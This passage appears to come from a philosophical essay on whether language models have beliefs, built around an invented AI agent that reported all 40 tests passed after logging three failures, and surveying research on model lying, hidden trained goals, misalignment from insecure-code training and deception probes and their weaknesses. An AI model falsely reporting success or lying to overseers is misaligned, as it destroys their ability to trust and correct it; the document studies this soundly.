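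This is reasonable when choosing how to predict the next thousand reports, because the engineers can treat an occasional failure as noise. But a tribunal has to decide about one report, and can't dismiss the event it is investigating. Dennett considers the objection that a close look at Ella's last moments would favour Brown. He grants this, but says that to find such details in advance, an observer would have to study how she works instead of interpreting her beliefs and desires. He also thinks such a late swing in the evidence doesn't refute Jones. Fodor would disagree, because he thinks beliefs are real only if the pattern that interpreters see also exists, more clearly, in the brain. For him, at most one of the engineers could be right.

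### Lewis's search for another constraint

Lewis accepted milder kinds of indeterminacy. He thought that nothing may settle how a sentence divides into meaningful parts. He also allowed that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several may be equally good compromises. He suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example.

David Lewis would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what someone believes. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he said, it would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this his credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it, since he would treat any counterexample as a reason to look for more constraints. It is still a sensible research policy, and it proved useful when Hilary Putnam produced a new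 argument for indeterminacy.

Putnam argued that even if a theory passed every test we could devise, we could still reinterpret its words in countless ways that made it true. Adding another constraint would not rule out these reinterpretations, because the words of the constraint could be reinterpreted too. Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, words and thoughts are about the more natural ones.

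Nelson Goodman's grue is a standard example of an unnatural property. In one version, "grue" applies to green things up to a certain date and to blue things after it. Until that date, everything a speaker has said about green emeralds fits the hypothesis that by "green" she means grue. Lewis replied that green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. This idea of naturalness was new to his philosophy in 1983, according to *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. He regarded fundamental physics as the best guide to which properties are perfectly natural, as *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains.

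Williams (2007) considers this interpretationists' best reply to such arguments about reference. It also applies directly to belief and desire. Schwarz, in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, notes that Lewis thought it was wrong to pose Putnam's problem as one about language, because the contents of people's attitudes settle what their words mean. Elliott gives the example of a basic desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. We shouldn't attribute that desire to anyone who seems simply to want a long life.

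Naturalness would exclude an assignment on which the agent wanted to make true reports except about these three tests on this particular afternoon. It does much less to exclude C, because false alarms and missed faults are not grue-like. The case against C is that it combines an ordinary belief with a strange desire. But B has a fault as well. Its desire is ordinary, but its belief is surprising, since the agent recorded three failures and should have gone on believing in them.

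If neither fault is clearly worse, the two assignments are rival compromises of the kind Lewis accepted, and his credo doesn't help us choose between them, though more facts about the agent might. If it often overlooks its own log entries in long tasks, the lapse that B attributes to it is less surprising. If its developers rewarded it for reporting success, it is more plausible that it had something like the desires C attributes to it. But such facts may not always break the tie.

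### What a standard of proof leaves open

A standard of proof specifies how sure a court must be to find a claim proved. In an English civil case, the court must think the claim more likely than not, while a criminal jury must be sure of guilt. Both standards assume that there is a fact to be sure or unsure about, as there is with the merchant's coins. If a tribunal had established that B and C were tied, and that nothing else could separate them, it would have no such fact to find, like the critic wondering about Hamlet's mole, and raising or lowering the standard would not help it decide.

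One option is an acquittal rule, under which the party who has to prove knowledge loses unless every best interpretation attributes that knowledge to the agent. This seems right if the developer faces punishment for the agent's alleged lie, since nobody should be punished for a lie when there is no fact that anyone lied. But it isn't a fact that the agent was honest either. If the law required the developer to prove that the agent did not know, the developer would lose on the same evidence, so the result would depend on who had the burden of proof.

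The law could instead set a tie-breaking rule, for instance that a system counts as believing whatever it has recorded until it records something else. Everyone would know the rule in advance, and developers would have a reason to build systems that consult their own logs. But a tribunal applying the rule would be ascribing a belief, so it should say that the law treats the system as having known, rather than that the system knew.

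A tribunal could also find that the matter is indeterminate. That would be the most accurate finding, but it would leave the parties without a result unless the law specified what should follow. On both B and C, the agent recorded three failures, still had the log and reported that every test had passed. Those facts might be enough to make someone pay compensation for the damage without any finding about what the agent believed.

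A tribunal will rarely be certain that it faces a tie. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent knew, a 25% chance that the agent didn't, and a 35% chance that there is no fact either way. A claimant who has to prove that the agent more likely than not knew should then lose. But if the tribunal overlooked the third possibility and compared only the first two, it would put the chance that the agent knew at 40/65, or about 62%, and the claimant would win.

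## What interpretivists and their critics say about language models

The agent that ran the 40 tests is invented, but companies now build agents like it on language models, programs that learn to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are also built on language models. The tribunal has mostly taken for granted that such a system believes something, even if it is hard to say what. Philosophers who have applied theories of belief to language models disagree about whether these systems believe anything, and those who think there are beliefs disagree about what has them.

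### Names that nobody had used before

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) starts from the view that a language model, like a photocopier or a printing press, passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because she is writing about him. The word on a photocopy of her page also refers to him, even if the page blew into the machine by accident, because the copy is causally connected to what she wrote.

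Most of what language models write could have borrowed its meaning in this way, even when the sentences are new. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another from its data. If it turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before.

Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a historical figure, make up a name for that person and state facts using the name. It described a "Marion Starlight" who became involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if ChatGPT did the task properly, nobody had used it for him in the text it learned from. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters,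 names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to the parts earlier, because they didn't exist.

On a standard theory, people introduce a new name by intending to use it for something. If ChatGPT intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, the theory easily explains why the name refers to him. Anyone who denies that ChatGPT has intentions has to find a human whose intentions could explain this instead.

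A language model's words may get their meaning from its developers' intentions. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that no one has thought about, and its reading still means something because of what its makers intended. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends this kind of view for chatbots. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team might build a model to chat with people while another built an identical one only to measure how probable sentences are. They argue that it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.

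They reject the user's intentions as the source of meaning because a model could receive the same prompt by chance from a random process, and the name it invented would still seem to refer. They think the reader is a better candidate, but that relying on the reader would count too many things as meaningful. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and the frog croaked only on nights before rain, listeners could use the croak to predict the next day's weather, but the frog would not be speaking English.

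Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names should raise our confidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose you are 30% confident that ChatGPT has intentions. You think there is a 90% chance that its invented names would refer if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If you then learn that they do refer, your confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.9}{0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.3}\approx 0.56$$

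But the argument's weakest step is to treat the name's reference as something we can observe. We observe only a text in which the name seems to refer, and a model without intentions might have produced the same text. If the chance of getting that impression was 95% with intentions and 90% without, someone who was 30% confident that the model has intentions should become only about 31% confident. Lederman and Mahowald reply that when a body of text seems meaningful, that is some evidence that it is, though they accept that wind can blow sand into the shape of words. They also have some sympathy for the view that most of what models write is meaningful but the names models invent are not.

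Interpretivism supports the same conclusion more directly. In Lederman and Mahowald's version, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions that are easy to work out in a wide range of circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails this test, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall.

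Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model then writes that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. We could in principle explain this by the model's training and its billions of internal calculations, but it is far easier to predict what the model will write by supposing that it believes Lu is a professor. Someone who is 40% confident in interpretivism, and sure that it implies that models have beliefs, should be at least 40% confident that they do.

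A convinced interpretivist doesn't need the invented names, since to her they are only more behaviour to explain. They matter most to people who are undecided about interpretivism. Lederman and Mahowald also stress that the conclusion implies little. On many philosophical theories fish and spiders have beliefs too, and interpretivism does not require a believer to be conscious or intelligent.

### From answers to a whole mind

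Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from things any user might say, such as that ChatGPT understood a question about the capital of France and answered it. They then add assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another. For instance, anything that answers a question must understand it, and anything that knows the answer must believe it. From these observations and assumptions, they conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions.

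Cappelen and Dever use ChatGPT's behaviour as evidence of its mental states, as a doctor uses a rash as evidence of measles. Their argument is not interpretivist, because they don't need to claim that the states consist in the behaviour.

Much of Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on its first step, the claim that ChatGPT answers questions. A sceptic will say that ChatGPT produced the word "Paris", and that calling this an answer is loose talk, like saying that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Cappelen and Dever reply partly that people tend to retract loose talk when challenged. Someone who says it is three o'clock will probably concede the point if told that it is two minutes past, but few users would take back the claim that ChatGPT answered their question. This suggests that users mean the claim literally, though they could still be wrong.

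Cappelen and Dever respond more convincingly to two common arguments on the other side. Some critics say that a language model is "just" a program that completes text. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just linen and cotton and has no value. Other critics point to models' mistakes. But children make things up, give irrelevant answers and cry over imaginary friends, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

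Cappelen and Dever also claim that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, can't help us discover its mental states. Duff's argument about brains lends this some support, because we need another way to tell when a system believes something before we can learn which of its internal states are beliefs. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) reach the milder conclusion that attempts to match a model's internal states to beliefs or desires are too fragile by themselves, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour.

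The milder conclusion is easier to defend. Doctors first had to recognise measles by its symptoms, but a blood test can now show that a patient with an unclear rash has it. Internal evidence can also count against attributing a mind. If engineers found that a model was looking up whole conversations, like Block's machine, they would have reason to doubt that it had understood the question about France.

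In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal evidence and behaviour separately. They argue that models meet the main conditions that several philosophical theories set for an inner state to represent something, such as carrying information about it or sharing its structure. Some object that models receive only text and never perceive the things it describes, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this prevents models from representing the world.

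They are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act on their representations, and say the evidence is not decisive. A representation that makes no regular difference to what a system does is more like an unused map than a belief. The evidence has improved since. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single estimated degree of belief predicted many of the most capable models' answers and choices across differently worded questions, though it did much worse with weaker models.

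### Quasi-beliefs

Discussions of what a model is likely to do often turn into arguments about whether it can believe anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) proposes the term "quasi-belief" so that people can put off that argument. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate interpretation scheme, as that of something that believes it. Quasi-desires are defined the same way.

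An interpretivist would say that this is what belief is. Chalmers offers it only as a definition of a new word, so a representationalist can consistently accept it. Both can say that a chatbot planning a dinner quasi-believes that one guest is allergic to nuts, and predict that it won't suggest pecan pie. They can still disagree about whether the chatbot believes it. In the abstract of a May 2026 lecture with the same title, Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as "at least quasi-agents", which allows that they may be more than that.

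Critics might object that models behave too erratically to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers answers that an interpretation needs only a core of consistency. A model that contradicts itself whenever it is asked about a certain topic may have no quasi-beliefs about that topic but many about others.

The term "quasi-belief" does not help us choose between equally good interpretations. On assignment B, the agent had lost track of the failures, and on assignment C, it lied about them. If the two are tied as accounts of what it believed, they are also tied as accounts of what it quasi-believed. The tribunal could therefore avoid deciding whether machines have real beliefs and still be unable to say whether this one had lost track of the failures or lied about them.

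### The model, the machine or the conversation

Anyone who attributes a belief to a language model has to decide what the belief belongs to. This is rarely a problem with people, because each has one body and one history. But one model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, with different information in each. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out the candidates that Chalmers considers.

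The model itself is a mathematical function fixed by its design and its weights, the numbers set in training. Chalmers rejects it because a function does not change as a conversation goes on, and because the same model behaves so differently in different conversations that no single character fits them all. He also rejects the hardware, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once.

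That leaves what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. But a company may switch models partway through a conversation, for example when a question needs more reasoning. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the problem as interpretivists in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to their definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, the task is then to find entities whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Goldstein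 and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole is not such an entity. So if "ChatGPT" means the model, the question in their title has no good answer, though it may have one for each smaller entity that passes the test.

The choice of subject matters to the tribunal. On the day of the 40 tests, the agent's model may also have been writing poems and translating letters for other people, and almost none of that activity was influenced by the three failed tests. It would be strange to say that the model as a whole knew about them. If the subject is the hardware, the machine that processed the failures may not be the one that produced the report.

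Suppose the company also replaced the agent's model after the tests ran but before the agent wrote the report. On the thread view, the subject that writes the report is the same subject that recorded the failures. On the virtual instance view, it is a new subject that has only read about them, and the tribunal would have to ask how much it took in.

Beckmann and Butlin base their argument for the virtual instance on how models work. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them when processing later tokens. When researchers asked a version of Claude to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, and seems to have guided what it wrote. If a different model had taken over two words into that line, it would have received those words but not the plan.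 It would have had to process the whole conversation again, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that when a conversation switches models, one mind replaces another.

They admit that this argument at least partly assumes representationalism. An interpretivist cares about the plan only if knowing about it helps her predict the conversation. If the second model continues much as the first would have, she has little reason to count two subjects. Whether the agent that wrote the report was the one that saw the tests fail may therefore depend on which theory of belief is right.

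The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no subject lasts through a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he holds that only the transcript and the model's weights connect one step to the next, and that this is too little to make a persisting mind. They reply that in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, each prediction after the first hundred tokens draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. But they report that when a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually recomputes all its intermediate results from the transcript, with almost no change. This supports Birch's view, because if the transcript and the weights are enough to recompute those results, it is hard to see what further connection the results provide.

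Smolin and Wilder have some evidence that instances of the same model can come to differ. They had a model reason several times about the same case, such as whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and asked it several times for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. An observer could still usually learn something about one instance from another. It therefore seems reasonable to attribute some beliefs to all instances of a model, such as that Paris is in France, and others only to the instance that reasoned its way to them.

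A single conversation may also be too large a unit. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares a model at the first stage of its training to an author who has to imagine the psychology of many characters. Later training makes the helpful assistant its usual character. Users can sometimes push a model out of this role, and it then behaves as though it had different values. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while similar models trained on secure code gave none.

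Beckmann and Butlin take such results to show that some characters are stable enough to recognise from one conversation to another, and they call these characters personas. They suggest that the subject of belief could also be a persona within one conversation, or a persona across all the conversations in which the model adopts it, but they don't claim that either view is correct. If the second view is correct, the agent might share its values with every other helpful assistant running on the same model, but it is hard to see how all those assistants could have known about the agent's three failed tests.

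### Does interpretivism attribute too much?

ELIZA, a 1960s program, kept people talking by turning their remarks into questions. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that we could say ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about them. He thinks that language models differ from ELIZA in kind, and that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

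Chalmers can accept a few quasi-desires in ELIZA, since he has not said that they are desires. An interpretivist can't respond this way, because for her there is no further question of whether quasi-desires are desires. Lederman and Mahowald answer on her behalf that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, beliefs and desires would not be the best explanation of its conversation. The hypothesis that it was looking up stock replies would predict more, including its blunders. They think that there is no comparably useful rival explanation for language models. Knowing that a model predicts the next word does not help anyone work out what it will write about Lu.

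This reply makes belief depend on what is easy to calculate, which varies with who is calculating. A being that could follow every step inside a language model could predict it without attributing beliefs to it. If the same being could follow every event in our brains, it could predict us that way too, but we would still have beliefs. An interpretivist can say, as Dennett does of his patterns, that the pattern is there whether or not a particular observer needs it. She then has to say how good a pattern must be to count as belief, and Lederman and Mahowald say only that the explanation must do "sufficiently well".

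*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a newer version of the over-attribution charge. It argues that we can make a mistake with language similar to seeing faces in clouds, a tendency called pareidolia. We perceive a mind because the words resemble what human thinkers say, even if they are not good enough evidence of one. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they would probably sound as if they had beliefs whether or not they did.

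*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines this style of argument, which tries to explain a model's behaviour without appealing to a mind, and the argument that models' apparent abilities break down in unfamiliar conditions. It finds neither conclusive. The first threatens Cappelen and Dever more than most interpretivists, because they treat ChatGPT's behaviour only as evidence of its beliefs, and another explanation of the behaviour weakens that evidence. An interpretivist who thinks that belief consists in a pattern of dispositions need not care where the pattern came from, unless she follows Davidson in requiring the right history. The second argument should worry her more, because an interpretation is a poor one if it fails whenever someone rewords the question.

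Other critics, including Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, object that language models lack intentions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes this objection seriously but wants to explain why chatbots are still useful. On widely held theories, words have meaning only if someone produces them intending to communicate, or follows the conventions of a language. If chatbots do neither, what they write is literally meaningless, yet people get reliable health information from them.

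Mallory's solution is that users engage in a kind of make-believe. Someone who says that a town is on the heel of Italy is treating the country as a boot, but he still tells his listener where the town is. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot as telling her something and learn facts by doing so. On this view, the agent's report that all 40 tests had passed was not literally a lie, or even a statement, although its overseers relied on it.

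Cappelen and Dever object to Mallory's make-believe account because people can stop pretending, whereas users seem unable to stop hearing a chatbot's replies as answers. This is not a strong objection, because make-believe can also be hard to stop. Once someone has pointed out that Italy looks like a boot, it is hard to stop seeing it as one. Invented names are a harder problem for Mallory, because "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre whether or not anyone is pretending. Mallory can reply that the name refers to him only within the make-believe, which we are so used to that we no longer notice it. An interpretivist would instead say that critics can't simply assume a model lacks intentions, because in her view it lacks them only if attributing them fails to explain what it does.

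Similar disagreements arise over whether models play roles. Dung and Thormann (2026) distinguish several theories that explain apparent deception by models as role-play, and say that researchers use the term in different and possibly contradictory ways. A lawyer for the agent's developer might argue that the agent was only playing a character who reports success. When an actor playing a thief pockets the silver on stage, we don't call him a thief, because he puts it back after the show and behaves honestly everywhere else. But if the agent behaved like the character in everything it did, including what it did with the software and how it answered its overseers, an interpretivist would have no other behaviour from which to work out what the agent itself believed.

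## Experiments that compare what a model says with what is inside it

Watching the agent for longer would not help if it stayed in character in everything it did. But researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times under different conditions and record every number it computes while it answers, which nobody can do with a human suspect. They mostly do this to find out when models lie, but the results also bear on the dispute about belief. If beliefs are patterns in what a system does and would do, a complete account of those patterns would include any belief that looking inside could reveal.

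### Asking again without the pressure

A model that understates the poverty rate in the United States may be lying or mistaken. To distinguish the two, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

Each of their 1,500 test cases concerns a proposition, such as that the poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement. The researchers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. A second language model reads the answers and records what each one commits the first model to. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers say that the model has no belief about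 the proposition and don't count anything it says about it as a lie. If the neutral answers agree with each other but contradict the model's response to the first prompt, they count that response as a lie.

Among ten widely used models, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the method matters more than the scores. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o answered, the researchers asked it a question designed to take the pressure off, and what it said about its own honesty matched their verdict in 83.6% of cases.

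Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, which don't include the speaker's lies. The neutral questions are a practical way to obtain such sentences from the model, because they remove its reasons for saying anything else. The consistency check is a modest version of Davidson's principle of coherence. The resulting belief is a disposition, since Ren and colleagues attribute it to the model even while the model is saying the opposite.

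Their rule works only if the neutral question removes the motive for lying without changing the belief, but the motive may remain. Under assignment C, the agent that ran the 40 tests considers a false alarm 361 times as bad as a missed fault. If it still had that preference when asked a neutral question, it would again say that every test had passed.

The belief may also change with the prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very difficult to persuade the model otherwise. Without those instructions Gemini says it is Gemini, so a rule like MASK's would count the claim as a lie. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the instructions changed what Gemini believed about itself.

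They also doubt that models take some of MASK's scenarios seriously. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President is questioning about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a thriller. The prompt itself supplies the facts in this group of scenarios, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that the benchmark asks no neutral questions for the group. Ren and colleagues tried to leave out obvious role-play and prompts that might change a model's mind, but they designed their scenarios to produce an intention to mislead and did not check for it in each case.

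### How to train a probe

Researchers can instead look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from these activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment with a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board or the rules. Researchers used probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

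A lie probe needs examples of lies and of honest statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) illustrates a common recipe, in which researchers place the same sentence about blue whales after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then record the activations at one or more points in the text and at one or more of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Each recording is a long list of numbers, *h*. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

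$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the score is close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest statements. The researchers then try the probe on new examples and choose a threshold above which they call a statement a lie. A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, they often use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

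*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) includes a useful check, a second classifier that is given only the words of each response. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the researchers have learned nothing from the activations that they couldn't have learned from the text.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it would be easier, but *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from that year, one of them by Anthropic, that training had accidentally put pressure on this reasoning. That pressure makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

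### One denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Researchers had trained the goal into one of them, so its denial was a lie, while the other's was true. With any written reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure and the same denial. The best probe, a small neural network that takes input from several layers and many positions at once, flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Alan Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in the same setting.

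The experiment shows that a probe can detect a difference between two models that one reply conceals, but not that all their possible behaviour would conceal it. It therefore supports representationalism less than it first appears to. The models differed internally and gave the same denial, but a denial is a very small part of what a model does. A burglar and an innocent neighbour can both say "I wasn't there", and no interpretivist thinks that they must therefore believe the same thing. The two models had different training, and we would expect them to behave differently when the goal was at stake.

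What a flag is worth also depends on how common lies are. If half of all such denials were lies, the chance that a flagged one was a lie would be

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.94}{0.5\times 0.94+0.5\times 0.03}\approx 0.97$$

If only one in a hundred were a lie, the chance would be

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.94}{0.01\times 0.94+0.99\times 0.03}\approx 0.24$$

and about three flags in four would be false alarms.

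Other recent results are less impressive. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by agents caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of the agents' actions. This kind of probe works from a record of Gemini's behavior, as an interpreter would, so it can't detect anything that Gemini represented but that didn't show in its behavior.

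A lie detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that almost perfectly distinguished truthful responses from lies that models were instructed to tell, but barely distinguished them from lies that models told without instruction. Perhaps it had learned to recognise the effects of the instruction. As far as the tribunal knows, nobody told the agent to lie about its 40 tests, so a detector like this would be of little use to the tribunal.

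### Right answers that a model doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models encode facts that they fail to state. They gave three fairly small models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every answer in four ways. Two scores measured how likely the model was to produce the answer, and a third measured how likely it was to say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth came from a probe trained on the model's activations for other questions.

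Gekhman and colleagues treat knowledge as a matter of ranking. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculate

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidate answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs when ranked by the probability of producing each answer, in five when ranked by the probability of saying "True", and in all eight when ranked by the probe.

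The probe's average score was 40% higher than the best other measure's, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 7% of questions, a model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge.

It is less clear that this is hidden belief. The probe's score is supposed to be the probability that an answer is correct, and it gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080. Both came out on top because the wrong answers scored even lower. A gambler who thinks one horse in a field of ten has the best chance doesn't necessarily believe it will win.

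The comparison with behaviour is also narrower than the study's definition of hidden knowledge requires. That definition calls for an internal score that beats every possible score based on the model's outputs, but the researchers tried only three such scores, with one wording of each question. An interpretivist would look first at how the model handles related facts, which the researchers left for future work. They did not check, for example, whether Gemma would list the B58 among Volvo's buses or direct someone with a broken B58 to a Volvo dealer.

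### Words that a model is ready to say

Researchers at Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises for general readers. They did not train a classifier on labelled examples. They measured how a small change in a model's activations at one layer would affect what it went on to say, then or later, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

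$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* is the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in the text, and *h*<sub>final,*t′*</sub> is the activation at the last layer and position *t′*, which is either *t* or a later position. The model computes its next word from this last-layer activation. The researchers apply *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* to an activation to get a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation would, on average, dispose the model to say. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

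The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" ranked high on the list. When they replaced the "soccer" component of its activations with a "rugby" one and changed nothing else, it said "rugby". Across fourteen categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers then split a model's whole representation of a concept into a part made up of these sayable words and a remainder. The sayable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the activations. Swapping the sayable part worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder worked in 5%. Most of what a model represents about a concept seems to have little effect on what it can report.

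In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". The copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation, so a representationalist will naturally say that the model was thinking something it did not express. But the lens could find "seven" only because the model's internal state tends to make it say "seven" in other circumstances, so the result also suits an interpretivist who counts dispositions as evidence.

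Another test is a problem for interpretivists who rely only on what a system would say. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, although the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens while it processed the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear. So a model can use information that it is not ready to report at that moment. The two tribunal members disagreed about whether the agent had to be ready only to mention the failures or also to go back to them, and these two kinds of readiness can occur separately.

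The lens finds words, and a word alone does not specify a belief. If "failed" had appeared as the agent wrote its report, the agent might have believed that three tests had failed, or that none had, or it might have been representing what its overseers were worried about. The researchers also say that the lens captures only part of what they are looking for, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary.

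### What would make an inner state a belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) have proposed four conditions for calling a model's inner state a belief. Roughly, the state should be accurate about matters that we would expect the model to get right, and logically coherent, so that the model does not represent both a sentence and its denial as true. It should also be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to do.

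Accuracy and coherence are close to Davidson's two principles of charity, but Herrmann and Levinstein apply them to a state inside the model, whereas Davidson applied them to a speaker. Uniformity and use are closer to representationalism.

Many probes do badly on uniformity. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. The researchers tried eight probes from earlier work. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

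However, every false answer in that test followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the instruction. The researchers then put the same instruction before the true answers too. The score of a probe that reads the model's activations while the model answers "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing.

They found one likely reason with a simpler test. A model has to add 7 and 6 and give its answer in square brackets. One prepared response is correct but in round brackets, and another is wrong but in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on cases like this, and the exception had scored far below chance on other tests. Many of the probes had apparently learned to detect whether a response followed instructions, which in their training examples usually matched whether it was true. The researchers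 then trained a new probe on examples that separate truth from following instructions, and it scored at least 0.9 on the role-playing answers of all three models. They expect it has learned other accidental associations that nobody has found yet.

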